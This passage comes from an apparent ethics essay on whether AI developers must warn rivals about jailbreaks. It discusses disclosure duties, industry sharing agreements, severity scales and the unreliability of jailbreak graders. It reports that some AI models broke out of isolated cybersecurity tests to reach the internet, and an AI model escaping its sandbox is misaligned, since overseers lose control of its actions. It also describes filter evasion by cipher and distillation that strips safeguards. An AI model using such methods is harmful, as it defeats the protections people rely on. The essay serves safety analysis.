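The rival can release the laboratory from this duty, since Principle F stops applying when the other party consents, but not from the duty of rescue, which the laboratory owes to the people at risk. Some of those people may also have relied on the laboratory. A hospital might choose a model partly because it has read that developers exchange warnings, although it would be hard to show that many customers do this.

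A rival can reasonably depend on the laboratory for part of the work of testing without depending on it for all of it. No company can test everything, so each has to decide where to look, and what it believes others are looking for will reasonably affect that decision. A sceptic can reply that dependence on a competitor is never reasonable, because the rival cannot see how much testing the laboratory does, and silence may only mean that nobody looked. On this view, a careful company would keep up its own tests and lose nothing when the warnings stop. The objection has some force, though it has the odd result that careful companies have weaker claims than careless ones.

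Philosophers also dispute whether expectations can create the duty. If the rival's only reason to expect a warning is that the laboratory has a duty to give one, and the duty exists only because the rival expects a warning, the explanation is circular. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raised this objection against Scanlon in 2003. They proposed that the social practice of promising first gives people a reason to expect performance, and that Scanlon's principle can then strengthen the duty. In *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, van Roojen argues that Scanlon can avoid the circularity without relying on a social practice.

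The circularity is easier to avoid in the laboratory's case because the rival can expect warnings after receiving them for a year, whether or not it thinks the laboratory owes them.

Another problem is the "profligate pal", Scanlon's example of someone who has broken so many promises that nobody believes his next one. If duties depend on expectations, the pal seems to have no duty to keep it, and an AI company with a bad enough record would likewise be free to break its next commitment. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but objects that his theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises.

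Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, avoids this problem by denying that promises exist mainly to give people information about the future. He holds that a promise gives its recipient the authority to decide whether the promiser must act. A company that promised to report flaws would then owe the reports even if everyone doubted it would send them, because it had let the recipients of the promise decide whether it must.

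Owens contrasts promises with predictions. In one example, a woman has hired a coach to take people to an anti-war demonstration, and a friend tells her that he will probably come but hasn't finally decided. He must not mislead her, and his prediction must be reasonable. If he changes his mind after reading the next morning's newspapers, he must tell her so that she can fill the seat, but he need not go. Most of what AI companies have said about warning one another is closer to such a prediction than to a promise.

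### Public commitments in 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed, among other things, to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. This is weaker than a promise to send warnings, so a company would have been unwise to cut its testing because of it. But a signatory that did nothing about the commitment for years could hardly claim to have kept it.

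In its 2023 statement on reporting vulnerabilities, Anthropic cited these commitments and compared its proposed process to coordinated disclosure in software security. It said it was already piloting the process with other laboratories, which it did not name. It committed to sharing what it learned with governments and other laboratories.

A partner in that pilot may have had good reason to expect warnings, depending on what Anthropic told it privately and how Anthropic then behaved. Everyone else could expect only that Anthropic would try to develop a process. But because Anthropic's statement called for such a process, the company would struggle to argue later that it saw no reason to tell a competitor about a significant risk.

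### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, went further. It announced in March 2025 that every member had signed an agreement on sharing information about risks from the most advanced AI (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). In June 2026, the Forum's executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that all six members were party to the agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

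The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Flaws.** The Forum's term is "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws". Its examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means tampering with the material from which a model learns.
- **Threats.** These are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods.
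- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The invented laboratory's jailbreak would clearly fall into the first category. A model's tendency to flatter its users probably would not, because the Forum limited the agreement to major risks to national security and public safety.

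The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lets members use the information they receive only for safety and security, and lists nine permitted uses. Members can use it to detect threats, train models to close known safety gaps, prepare for incidents, design safety tests and improve safeguards. They can also use it for safety research, internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding and repairing weaknesses in their own systems. None of these uses would allow a member to quote a rival's jailbreak in a sales pitch. A company that shares a flaw therefore relies on the recipients too, to keep to these uses, and they would wrong it if they used the information to win its customers.

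The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, covers the first year of the Forum's information-sharing agreement. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, and it planned a trial of sharing information with companies outside the Forum. In May it said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

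This is the Forum's account of its own programme, and outsiders cannot check much of it. The Forum didn't say how many flaws members have shared, how quickly they report what they find, or whether any of them has held something back, and it gave no example of a shared flaw that a member repaired. The Future of Life Institute, which assesses AI companies' safety practices, had written in November 2025 that "details on implementation and use are unclear". The later reports make it more credible that members exchange jailbreaks, but they don't show that any member could safely test less as a result.

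The Forum has consistently described the agreement as voluntary and as enabling companies to share. Permission to share seems unlikely, by itself, to lead anyone to expect a warning. Similarly, neighbours who join a group chat for reporting burglars don't thereby promise to report anything. But suppose that for a year they post about every stranger who tries a door handle, and one family leaves a window open because it has seen no messages that evening. A neighbour who watched a burglar work his way down the street and posted nothing has let that family down, because the family relied on the year of messages much more than on the fact that the neighbours had joined the chat.

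Likewise, a Forum member that has reported every serious jailbreak for a year, and knows that the others plan their testing accordingly, has created an expectation that the agreement alone did not. If a member has reported only occasionally and with no pattern, the others can't infer anything from its silence and shouldn't depend on it.

Calling the agreement voluntary also gives members some protection. Scanlon accepts that someone who says "I firmly intend to do X, but I don't promise to" is not bound by Principle F, and Thomsen notes that adding such a remark is a small burden. But as Owens argues, a person who gives others information they will act on must be honest and reasonable, and must tell them if the information becomes false, whatever disclaimer he attaches. He can escape these duties only by withdrawing or weakening what he said. A member that has regularly warned the others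 may therefore be free to stop, but it must tell them, and it should keep reporting serious flaws until they have had time to adjust.

### Fair play among companies that warn each other

A company can also wrong others by accepting their warnings and sending none, even if the others never expected any from it. H. L. A. Hart described the principle behind this complaint in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). When people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict each of them, those who have followed the rules have a right that others who benefited follow them too. John Rawls developed the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person must do her part in an institution if it is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

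Suppose six companies each find one serious jailbreak a year that works on all their models, and report it to the other five. Each company does one investigation and gets the results of six. If one of them keeps its discovery to itself, it still gets the results of six, while the others get only five. It saves the trouble of reporting and keeps an advantage, but only because the others still report what they find.

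Companies can contribute fairly without contributing equally. A company with a hundred testers will find more flaws than a company with five, and each does its part by reporting what it finds. A company could avoid having anything to report by testing only its own models, although those tests may still reveal flaws that other companies' models share.

Rawls's wording makes the principle hard to apply to the Forum, because it asks people to do their part "as defined by the rules". If the rules leave sharing up to each member, a member that never shares has broken none of them. But people can take unfair advantage of an arrangement without breaking a stated rule. A man who accepts a drink in every round and never buys one breaks no rule of the pub, but his friends are right to resent it. The Forum has described information sharing as reciprocal and dependent on trust, so each member should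 expect the others to want something in return. How much they can fairly demand depends on understandings among the members that outsiders can't see.

Deliberately exploiting other developers would be wrong even without an established practice. Another of Scanlon's principles, M, forbids getting someone to do something by leading them to expect a return that one does not intend to give, when one can foresee that they will suffer a significant loss. A laboratory would violate this principle if it obtained its rival's collection of jailbreaks by falsely hinting that it would send its own, and could foresee that the rival would suffer a significant loss, even if the two had never exchanged anything before.

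The best-known objection to fair play comes from Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. One man has enjoyed listening from his window, and now it is his turn. Nozick denies that he must give up his day, because people can't put someone in their debt by giving him things he didn't ask for.

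Some warnings are like those broadcasts. A developer that receives an unexpected email about a weapons jailbreak in its model can't reasonably ignore it, so reading the email and repairing the model doesn't show that the developer has joined a cooperative scheme. Rawls's requirement of voluntary acceptance excludes this case. Forum members are in a different position because they signed an agreement and can use the jailbreak collections they receive under it.

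Companies outside the Forum therefore owe little under this principle. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, which makes the Grok models and isn't a member, systematically shares information about model failures with other companies. Not sharing isn't free-riding if xAI gets nothing from those companies. A company also doesn't free-ride by failing to start a practice that doesn't yet exist, as van Roojen observes of promising. A company that reads a published paper about jailbreaks is no more a free-rider than any other reader. But if a non-member takes part in the Forum's planned trial and accepts members' reports, it should be ready to send its own.

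Fair play doesn't oblige members to warn non-members either. Rawls's duty is owed to those who sustain the practice, so if a company kept a jailbreak to itself, every contributing member could complain, even one whose own models were unaffected. More worryingly, the people the jailbreak could kill could not complain on this ground, because they never took part. If the jailbreak helped someone build a biological weapon, fair play would count only five competitors as wronged by the company's silence, and would leave out the most important victims. Users of Grok are in as much danger from a flaw as users of Claude, and a Forum member that finds a flaw in Grok still has the duty of rescue towards them.

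Rawls's other condition is that the institution be just. An arrangement that gave six large companies early notice of dangerous flaws, but refused it to smaller companies whose models had the same flaws, might fail that test. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can exchange. If the Forum's trial with other developers goes ahead, it will partly address the exclusion and give those developers a duty to contribute that they don't have now.

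### Contribution to the danger

A person who notices a broken fence beside a pond ought to phone the owner. If she broke the fence herself while climbing over it, she may also have to stand guard until someone arrives, even if she misses her train, and pay for the repair. If she walked away and a child drowned, she would have helped to cause the death, whereas a stranger would only have failed to prevent it. Most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them, so she may have to sacrifice more than the slight or moderate amount that rescue usually requires. Barry's limit on what rescuers must sacrifice can be raised by special features of a case, and having helped to create the danger is plausibly one of them.

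A developer can owe more than a bystander would when it finds a flaw in a component it released. Suppose a laboratory published a small open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, that screens requests for dangerous content. A rival built this filter into its own product, and the laboratory now discovers that the filter doesn't catch requests written in a simple cipher. It can't recall the copies. A bystander who found the flaw would only need to send the rival a clear description. The laboratory should also try to find out who else uses the filter, and perhaps spend several weeks on a repaired version. The rival shares the blame if it installed a free filter without testing it, but the laboratory still has these additional duties.

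Publishing an attack can also contribute to the danger, because it can show anyone how to exploit a weakness that nobody was exploiting. The Frontier Model Forum said it had helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. It didn't say how much time those companies had to respond before the attacks became public. The timing matters because a developer that learns of an attack only when the paper appears has to repair its model while attackers are reading the same instructions.

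A laboratory may therefore have to postpone publishing a paper. It may also have a duty to find out which other developers are affected, which a bystander would rarely have. If it intends to publish a jailbreak, it should first check which other developers' models are vulnerable, since it can't warn companies it doesn't know are affected.

The publisher may be right to object that attackers would have discovered the method anyway and that publication helps defenders too. These points may justify publishing in the end, but they don't justify skipping the warning, because a few weeks' notice removes some of the danger and leaves the benefits of publication almost intact.

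A company that hosts another developer's model, as Amazon hosts Anthropic's, contributes to the danger from a flaw for as long as it runs the model. The harmful answers come from its computers, and it earns money from the customers who ask for them. The host may have done nothing wrong before it learns of the flaw, but if it then carries on as before, it is doing more than failing to help. Besides passing on the warning, it may have to restrict the model or stop selling access until the developer fixes the flaw, and so lose revenue that a bystander would not have to give up. An investor contributes less directly, because its money supports the whole company and it usually has no control over a particular model.

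Developers learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use the same software, so almost all of them have contributed in some way to each other's models. If inventing a widely used training method made a company responsible for every flaw in every model trained with it, we could no longer use contribution to tell who is more than a bystander. A sensible limit is to count a contribution only if the company's work made a substantial and foreseeable difference to the particular danger. The laboratory's filter meets this test, but a general paper on training doesn't.

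Even then, the facts may be uncertain. Barry (2005), in *Applying the Contribution Principle*, considers what people should do when they don't know whether, or how much, they have contributed to a harm. For a developer, this uncertainty matters less when responding takes little effort. If the laboratory suspects that its filter caused the problem, it should tell the rival immediately and can settle who pays for the repair later.

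People also disagree about how much a company owes if it contributed to the danger without being at fault. Suppose the laboratory tested the filter thoroughly and nobody could have predicted the cipher. It seems unfair to demand as much from it as from a laboratory that had skipped the tests. But someone has to put things right, and the laboratory should still do more than someone who played no part in the danger, because it chose to release the filter and the people at risk had no say in it.

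Distillation, training one model on the answers of a more powerful one, is a harder case. Meserole told Congress that when companies do this against the provider's terms, they can transfer the powerful model's capabilities without its safeguards. Suppose the rival did this to the laboratory's model, and the resulting model now answers questions about nerve agents. The laboratory contributed to the danger, but roughly as a car's owner contributes to a thief's accident. If it took reasonable precautions against copying, it seems to have no special duty to bear the consequences. If it had noticed the copying months earlier and let it continue because the rival was a paying customer, the laboratory would be much more like the woman who broke the fence.

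## How serious and how certain the flaw must be

The duty of rescue requires a warning only if the flaw could cause serious harm and the finder has some reason to think it is real. The greater the possible harm, the weaker that reason can be. A walker who smells smoke in a dry forest should phone the fire service straight away, even though it may only be a barbecue, but someone who smells burnt toast in an office can check the kitchen first. A laboratory with a suspicious test result therefore has to estimate how much harm the flaw could cause and how likely it is to be real before it can tell whether it has a duty to warn its rival.

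### What makes a flaw severe

A flaw that could get people killed is worse than one that could cost them money or embarrass them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) builds on twelve hazard categories that cover physical, non-physical and context-dependent harms. Categories like these leave out scale, since a model that explains how to poison one person and a model that explains how to poison a city's water supply both threaten physical harm.

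The number of people affected therefore needs its own estimate. Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that severity assessments must separate harm to individuals from harm to society. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user puts one person's life at risk, while a flaw that helps an attacker shut down a power grid endangers everyone who depends on it.

A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can recall a leaked medical record. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) accounts for whether harm can be undone in its scale for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and file storage. The scale grades an agent by the worst action it took. An attempt that a defence blocked ranks near the bottom, at level 1. Deleting a file that the drive cannot restore is level 3, sending an attacker's message to an outside address is level 4, and sending data out and then deleting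 the record of it is level 6. Counting only successful attacks missed some of this, since one defence had a recorded attack success rate of zero but still let through an action outside the agent's proper scope.

Finally, severity depends on what an attacker could do without the flaw. Anthropic applied this test first in a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it published in the summer of 2026. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, the lowest level, whatever its other features. Otherwise, the scale scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

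Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious hole in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, and no other tool could have done so then, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same hole today, the jailbreak scores zero because every security scanner already detects it. Anthropic relied on a similar comparison in June 2026, when it argued that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to do.

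The comparison can mislead when a flaw is transferable. If five companies' models all explain how to make a nerve agent, each company can conclude that its own model adds nothing to what the other four provide, so none repairs its model. A finder should instead ask what attackers would still have if every affected developer that can repair its model did so. They would still have textbooks, search engines and open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

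The draft scale also needs adapting before a finder can use it to decide whether to warn. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets the lowest score for how easily attackers could obtain it. That makes sense for a developer that has already received the report, but a laboratory that hasn't told anyone could use its own silence to justify rating the flaw as less severe. The laboratory should instead estimate how soon someone else is likely to find the same jailbreak.

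Whoever grades a flaw's severity may have a stake in the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that developers grade jailbreaks in their own models, often by criteria they don't publish, and can protect their reputations by grading them low. A competitor that finds a flaw is tempted to grade it high. For flaws in other people's software, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainers about severity, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, whereas OpenAI says it may disclose anyway if views differ materially. A private warning doesn't require the two laboratories to agree on severity. The one that found the flaw can send its honest estimate, and its rival can make its own before deciding what to repair.

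### Reproducible but trivial

Suppose a tester finds a phrase that makes the rival's model swear every time, on every account. The laboratory can be very certain of this flaw and still have no duty of rescue to report it, because swearing does too little harm for anyone to need rescuing. Repeating the test makes the laboratory more confident that the flaw exists, but it doesn't make the harm any more serious.

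Developers draw a similar line when they pay for reports. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for safety problems in its products. Attacks that use someone else's text to hijack a user's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI does take some jailbreaks seriously. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked researchers for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of the company's questions about biological and chemical dangers.

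A 50% requirement is a reasonable way to keep a bounty programme manageable, but it would be a poor test of whether people are in danger. If a jailbreak works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries it twenty times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

A request that the developer's filters block may be harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. An outsider who gets an answer to a normally blocked question may therefore have found only a minor jailbreak.

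A trivial failure can be a sign of a serious one. For example, a phrase that makes a model swear might work by disabling all of its safety training, so the tester should try the phrase with a few seriously harmful requests before dismissing it.

### Why an outsider can rarely be certain

AI models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to each of four small open-weight models, 20 times per request. He varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses, and the seed, the number that starts the random choices. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests were refused on some runs and at least partly answered on others. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the overall verdict (refused or answered) 92.5% of the time.

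Larsen's requests contained no jailbreaks, and his models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so those rates may not apply to a rival's flagship model. More encouragingly, requests about self-harm gave the most stable results, while requests to reproduce copyrighted text gave the least. Models may respond more consistently where their training gave clear guidance, although jailbreaks are designed to overcome that training.

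Testers also make mistakes when they grade answers. Most laboratories can't pay experts to read thousands of them, so they use other AI models as graders. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common graders with human verdicts. The best one, JADES, wrongly counted between 3.9% and 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes. Another, JailbreakBench, agreed with the humans on 85.5% of answers in a set where only 73 of 330 jailbreaks had succeeded, but more than a third of the jailbreaks it counted as successes had failed. When real successes are rare, even a small error rate among the many failures produces a lot of false alarms.

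*JailMeter* (2026) tested graders on the same 330 answers and found one that caught 98.6% of the real successes but was right only 29.1% of the time when it reported one. A grader that called every answer a success would have been right 22% of the time. Another grader, StrongReject, recognised only about 26% of the real successes. Yet when Mu ran StrongReject on the same answers, its overall score implied that it recognised at least 74%. The two studies may have run the same grading instructions on different AI models. Whatever the cause, a laboratory can't assume that its own copy of a grader will match the published error rate.

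Graders can also miss real flaws. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) changed only the grader and kept the questions, answers and marking instructions the same. On one set of 900 answers, small graders counted 1.0% as compliant, compared with a figure of 24.8% for the same answers. The small graders had mostly marked compliant answers as evasive. A clean result from such a grader would not justify dismissing a tester's suspicion.

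Even when a laboratory correctly judges that a model complied with a harmful request, the model's answer may not help anyone. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. A recipe for a toxin may sound confident but get a crucial step wrong, and only a specialist could tell. The laboratory therefore needs someone who can judge the chemistry as well as someone who can judge whether the model refused.

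Even careful testers see only part of a rival's product. The rival may run filters that outsiders can't inspect, or change the model without announcing it. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester whose software recorded the answer but dropped the notice would blame the wrong model. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reported that when someone publicly claimed to have broken the model within days of its launch, Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not get past its filters. Outsiders could not easily settle who was right. Even OpenAI, which had Anthropic's cooperation when it tested Claude models in 2025, warned that differences in access and familiarity made it difficult to compare them fairly with its own models.

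### What a positive result is worth

Suppose the laboratory's routine tests produce 1,000 suspicious results in rivals' models, and experience suggests that 5% of them, or 50, are real and dangerous flaws. A further test catches 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so it will flag 45 of the 50 real flaws and 95 of the 950 others. Only 45 of the 140 flagged results, or 32%, are real, so a flagged result is still more likely to be a false alarm than a real flaw.

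The laboratory runs a second, independent test with the same accuracy on those 140 suspicions. On average, it flags 40.5 of the 45 real flaws and 9.5 of the 95 false alarms, so 81% of the suspicions flagged by both tests are real. Of the 860 suspicions that the first test clears, only 5, or about 0.6%, are real.

The probability rises from 32% to 81% only if the two tests are independent, and tests that use the same grader usually aren't. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found that reported success rates can depend more on the grader than on the jailbreak. If the second test repeats 70% of the first one's false alarms because the same grader makes the same mistakes, it flags 66.5 false results beside the 40.5 real ones, and the probability rises only to 38%. When the tester in the laboratory repeated her jailbreak from another account, she ruled out a fluke or a peculiarity of the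 first account, but not a mistake in marking the answers. An expert who read twenty of those answers would provide better evidence than a hundred repetitions with the same grader.

The 5% starting figure is also a choice, and it would be too low for a method that has already worked on several models. For example, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If the starting probability were 50%, a single positive result from the same test would raise it to 90%.

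### A rule for weighing a warning

A simple rule can combine severity and certainty with the cost of warning. It is illustrative, and no law or industry standard requires it. The finder should warn if

p·f·H > k·c + (1 − p)·a

Here p is the probability that the flaw is real, and f is the chance that the warning averts the harm, which depends on what the affected developer can and will do. H is the expected harm if the flaw is real and nobody gives warning. It allows for the possibility that no attacker will use the flaw, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 billion disaster counts as $50 million. On the other side, c is what the finder gives up by giving the warning, including staff time, and a is what the recipient loses from a false alarm.

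The remaining term, k, is the weight the finder may give its own costs. An impartial finder would set k at 1 and count its own dollar the same as anyone else's. Most people think we may favour ourselves to some extent. If k is 5, the finder may keep its money unless the warning would do more than about five times as much good as it costs. A finder that helped create the danger should use a lower figure.

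Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability at which a warning is due, (k·c + a) ÷ (f·H + a). Suppose H is $50 million, f is 0.3, a is $50,000 and k is 5. If a full warning, with a careful write-up and a reproducible demonstration, costs the laboratory $100,000 (c), the threshold is $550,000 divided by $15.05 million, or about 3.7%. The table shows how the threshold changes if the laboratory gives its own cost no extra weight, or sends a short notice instead.

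| Form of warning | c | k | Lowest p at which a warning is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full warning | $100,000 | 5 | 3.7% |
| Full warning | $100,000 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Provisional notice | $10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

These thresholds are low because the harm is much larger than the costs. A suspicion with a 5% chance of being right meets all of them without further testing. The swearing chatbot does not meet the threshold for a full warning, even if the laboratory is certain of the flaw. When p is 1, the rule reduces to f·H > k·c, and on these figures a full warning is due only for a harm above about $1.7 million.

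### Provisional notices

Certainty makes the most difference for intermediate harms, where lower certainty reduces the duty from a full warning to a provisional notice before removing it entirely. If H is $5 million and everything else stays the same, the threshold is 35% for a full warning and 6.5% for a provisional notice. A laboratory with a 5% suspicion owes its rival neither. One positive test raises the probability to 32%, which requires a provisional notice, and a second independent positive test raises it to 81%, which requires a full warning.

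In a provisional notice, the finder tells the affected developer that it has seen signs of a serious flaw but hasn't confirmed it. The notice needs to include the model and version, the means of access, what the model did and how often, and a person to contact. It can be brief; the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed has up to 30 fields but requires only 6. The sender should state which checks it has made and which it has left out. When Anthropic reports software flaws to maintainers, it labels the ones that its AI tools discovered.

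A short notice may achieve less than a full report, because engineers who can't reproduce a flaw may set it aside. If f fell from 0.3 to 0.1 for that reason, the threshold for a notice about the $50 million harm would rise from 0.7% to 2.0%, still well below the 3.7% for a full warning. The rival may also reasonably wait for the details before starting its own search, so a laboratory that sends a notice has to tell the rival if it drops the matter or finds that it was mistaken.

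### When the finder must investigate further

A laboratory could stay below any threshold of certainty for warning others by refusing to run the next test. It should therefore also have a duty to investigate when it already has a sign of serious harm, another check could change what it ought to do, and the check would take little effort compared with what is at stake. This duty does not require it to search every rival's model for flaws.

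The $5 million case meets these conditions. At 5% the laboratory should send nothing, but a further test has a 14% chance of coming back positive, which would justify a provisional notice. Under the rule, the chance to send that notice is worth about $56,000, so if the test costs $1,000 in staff time, the laboratory should run it, even with that cost weighted five times. When the evidence is already strong and the harm is large, another week of tests would only delay the warning.

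The rival can often investigate a flaw better than the laboratory that found it. It knows which filters were running, which version answered and whether anyone else has tried the same trick. After Anthropic learned that its models had broken out of supposedly isolated cybersecurity tests, it searched about 481 million records of their activity. An automatic scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found that only the four incidents already known were serious. No outsider could have made that search, which also illustrates how rarely a first sign of trouble leads to anything. Once the laboratory has given notice, most of the duty to investigate passes to the rival, unless the laboratory has something the rival lacks, such as a biologist who can tell whether a recipe would work.

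### Tired engineers, guessed numbers and catastrophes

Security engineers rightly complain that false alarms wear out their attention. If the laboratory reported all 1,000 of its suspicions, 950 would be wrong, and the rival's staff would soon stop reading the reports. The $50,000 in the rule covers the time they spend on one false alarm but leaves out the harm that follows if they later ignore a real warning. If the laboratory's record of false alarms cut the chance that a warning works from 0.3 to 0.03, the threshold for a full warning about a $50 million harm would rise from 3.7% to 35%.

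This is a good reason to run cheap tests before reporting a flaw. One test would cut the false alarms from 950 to 95 and miss 5 of the 50 real flaws, and a second would cut them to about 10 and miss about 5 more. Anthropic generally has a human researcher confirm each software flaw before it sends a report, and it doesn't send large numbers to one project without first trying to agree on a pace. It makes an exception for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A laboratory that finds two hundred jailbreaks with the same cause should send one report about the cause. Even with these measures, ten laboratories that each behave sensibly could still send a small developer more reports than it can handle.

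The rule's inputs are guesses. H could be $5 million rather than $50 million, and that difference alone raises the threshold from 3.7% to 35%, so the laboratory shouldn't trust a result that barely passes. But many results don't depend on the exact figures. At a probability of 81%, a full warning is due even if the harm is only $2.1 million, less than a twentieth of the original guess. If a warning passes on both pessimistic and optimistic estimates, the laboratory can stop arguing about them. If it doesn't, the laboratory at least knows which figure to investigate. Someone with no stake in the answer should make the estimates, since the laboratory's managers may exaggerate the cost of warning and its testers may exaggerate their discovery. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish severity criteria detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply, which would further reduce the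 guesswork.

The rule works worst for catastrophes. If the expected harm is $1 trillion, the threshold for a full warning falls to about two in a million, so the laboratory would have to report almost any odd answer about viruses. Such a rule will either flood the rival with reports or stop being taken seriously by the people who are supposed to follow it. The dollar figure is also doubtful, because no sum of money expresses what it would mean for a million people to die. Small changes in this invented number would determine whether the laboratory had to give a full warning.

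For possible mass-casualty harms, a minimum standard of evidence is better than a calculation. If the failure happens more than once, and a qualified person thinks the answers would give real help to someone planning an attack, the laboratory should send a provisional notice the same day without trying to estimate the harm. With less evidence, it should check first. Anthropic's draft scale also leaves room for judgement, since graders may raise a jailbreak above its calculated level but may never lower it. One reason to raise it is that a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. A tester who gets one convincing answer about spreading a pathogen, and can't get it again, should therefore show it to a biologist that afternoon. If the biologist is alarmed, the laboratory should tell the rival and say that it has seen the answer only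 once.

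## What a warning costs the developer that gives it

The duty of rescue requires a warning only if the finder can reasonably bear the burden of giving it, so a developer that would rather stay silent has a reason to exaggerate that burden. The laboratory that found the weapons jailbreak could cite its testers' time, the risk of revealing its secret methods, and legal trouble, all of which can be real burdens. It could also cite the customers it hopes to win from its rival, but it is less clear that this counts, because the laboratory would win them only if the rival's model stayed dangerous.

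### Staff time, methods and reprisals

Suppose that checking the jailbreak, writing it up and approving the message takes 40 hours of the tester's time at $150 an hour, 20 of a chemist's at $300 and 15 of a lawyer's at $600. The warning then costs $21,000, of which $9,000 is for the lawyer and $6,000 each for the tester and the chemist. These figures are invented, but they show how legal review can be the largest expense. The total excludes the hours the tester spent before she found the jailbreak, because the laboratory would have spent them anyway.

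A report can also reveal how the finder tests models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that discourage developers from reporting safety information: losing commercial secrets to competitors, damage to their reputation, legal liability, and the fear that competitors won't report in return. The paper mostly concerns developers reporting on their own systems, but a finder has secrets too. If the laboratory used an automated tool that took a year to build, the rival might infer from a detailed report how the tool operates. The laboratory can usually avoid this by sending the prompts that worked without sharing the tool.

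If the laboratory's own model has the same flaw, the warning gives a competitor a working attack on it, and the laboratory will be tempted to finish its own repair before telling anyone. But the rival's model stays dangerous during even a short delay, and the rival is unlikely to use the attack. A warning may also have regulatory consequences. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less information with one another if doing so triggers a duty to report to the authorities.

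Finally, the rival might retaliate. It could close the laboratory's accounts, cancel a contract or search the laboratory's models for something embarrassing to publish. Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025 over an alleged breach of contract, which had nothing to do with a warning but shows how easily a developer can shut out a competitor. Later that month the two companies published criticisms of each other's models by agreement, so unwelcome findings don't always lead to reprisals. A rival that searched the laboratory's models out of spite might find real flaws, which would help the public. Closing the laboratory's accounts would be worse for the public, because the laboratory could no longer look for further jailbreaks in the rival's models.

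### Terms of use, computer misuse and trade secrets

Companies that sell access to AI models commonly forbid customers to use the models to build competing ones or to reverse-engineer them. It is unclear whether a laboratory breaks such terms when it compares a rival's safeguards with its own before a launch, because the results may influence the new product. If it does, the rival could close its accounts or sue for breach of contract. However, the laboratory would have committed the breach by running the tests, and the warning would only reveal it to the rival.

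The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. By similar reasoning, a tester who types strange questions into an ordinary paid account with a rival developer is probably not committing a crime. However, the Court left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of access. A tester who opened a new account under a false name after the rival had banned her would run a much greater risk.

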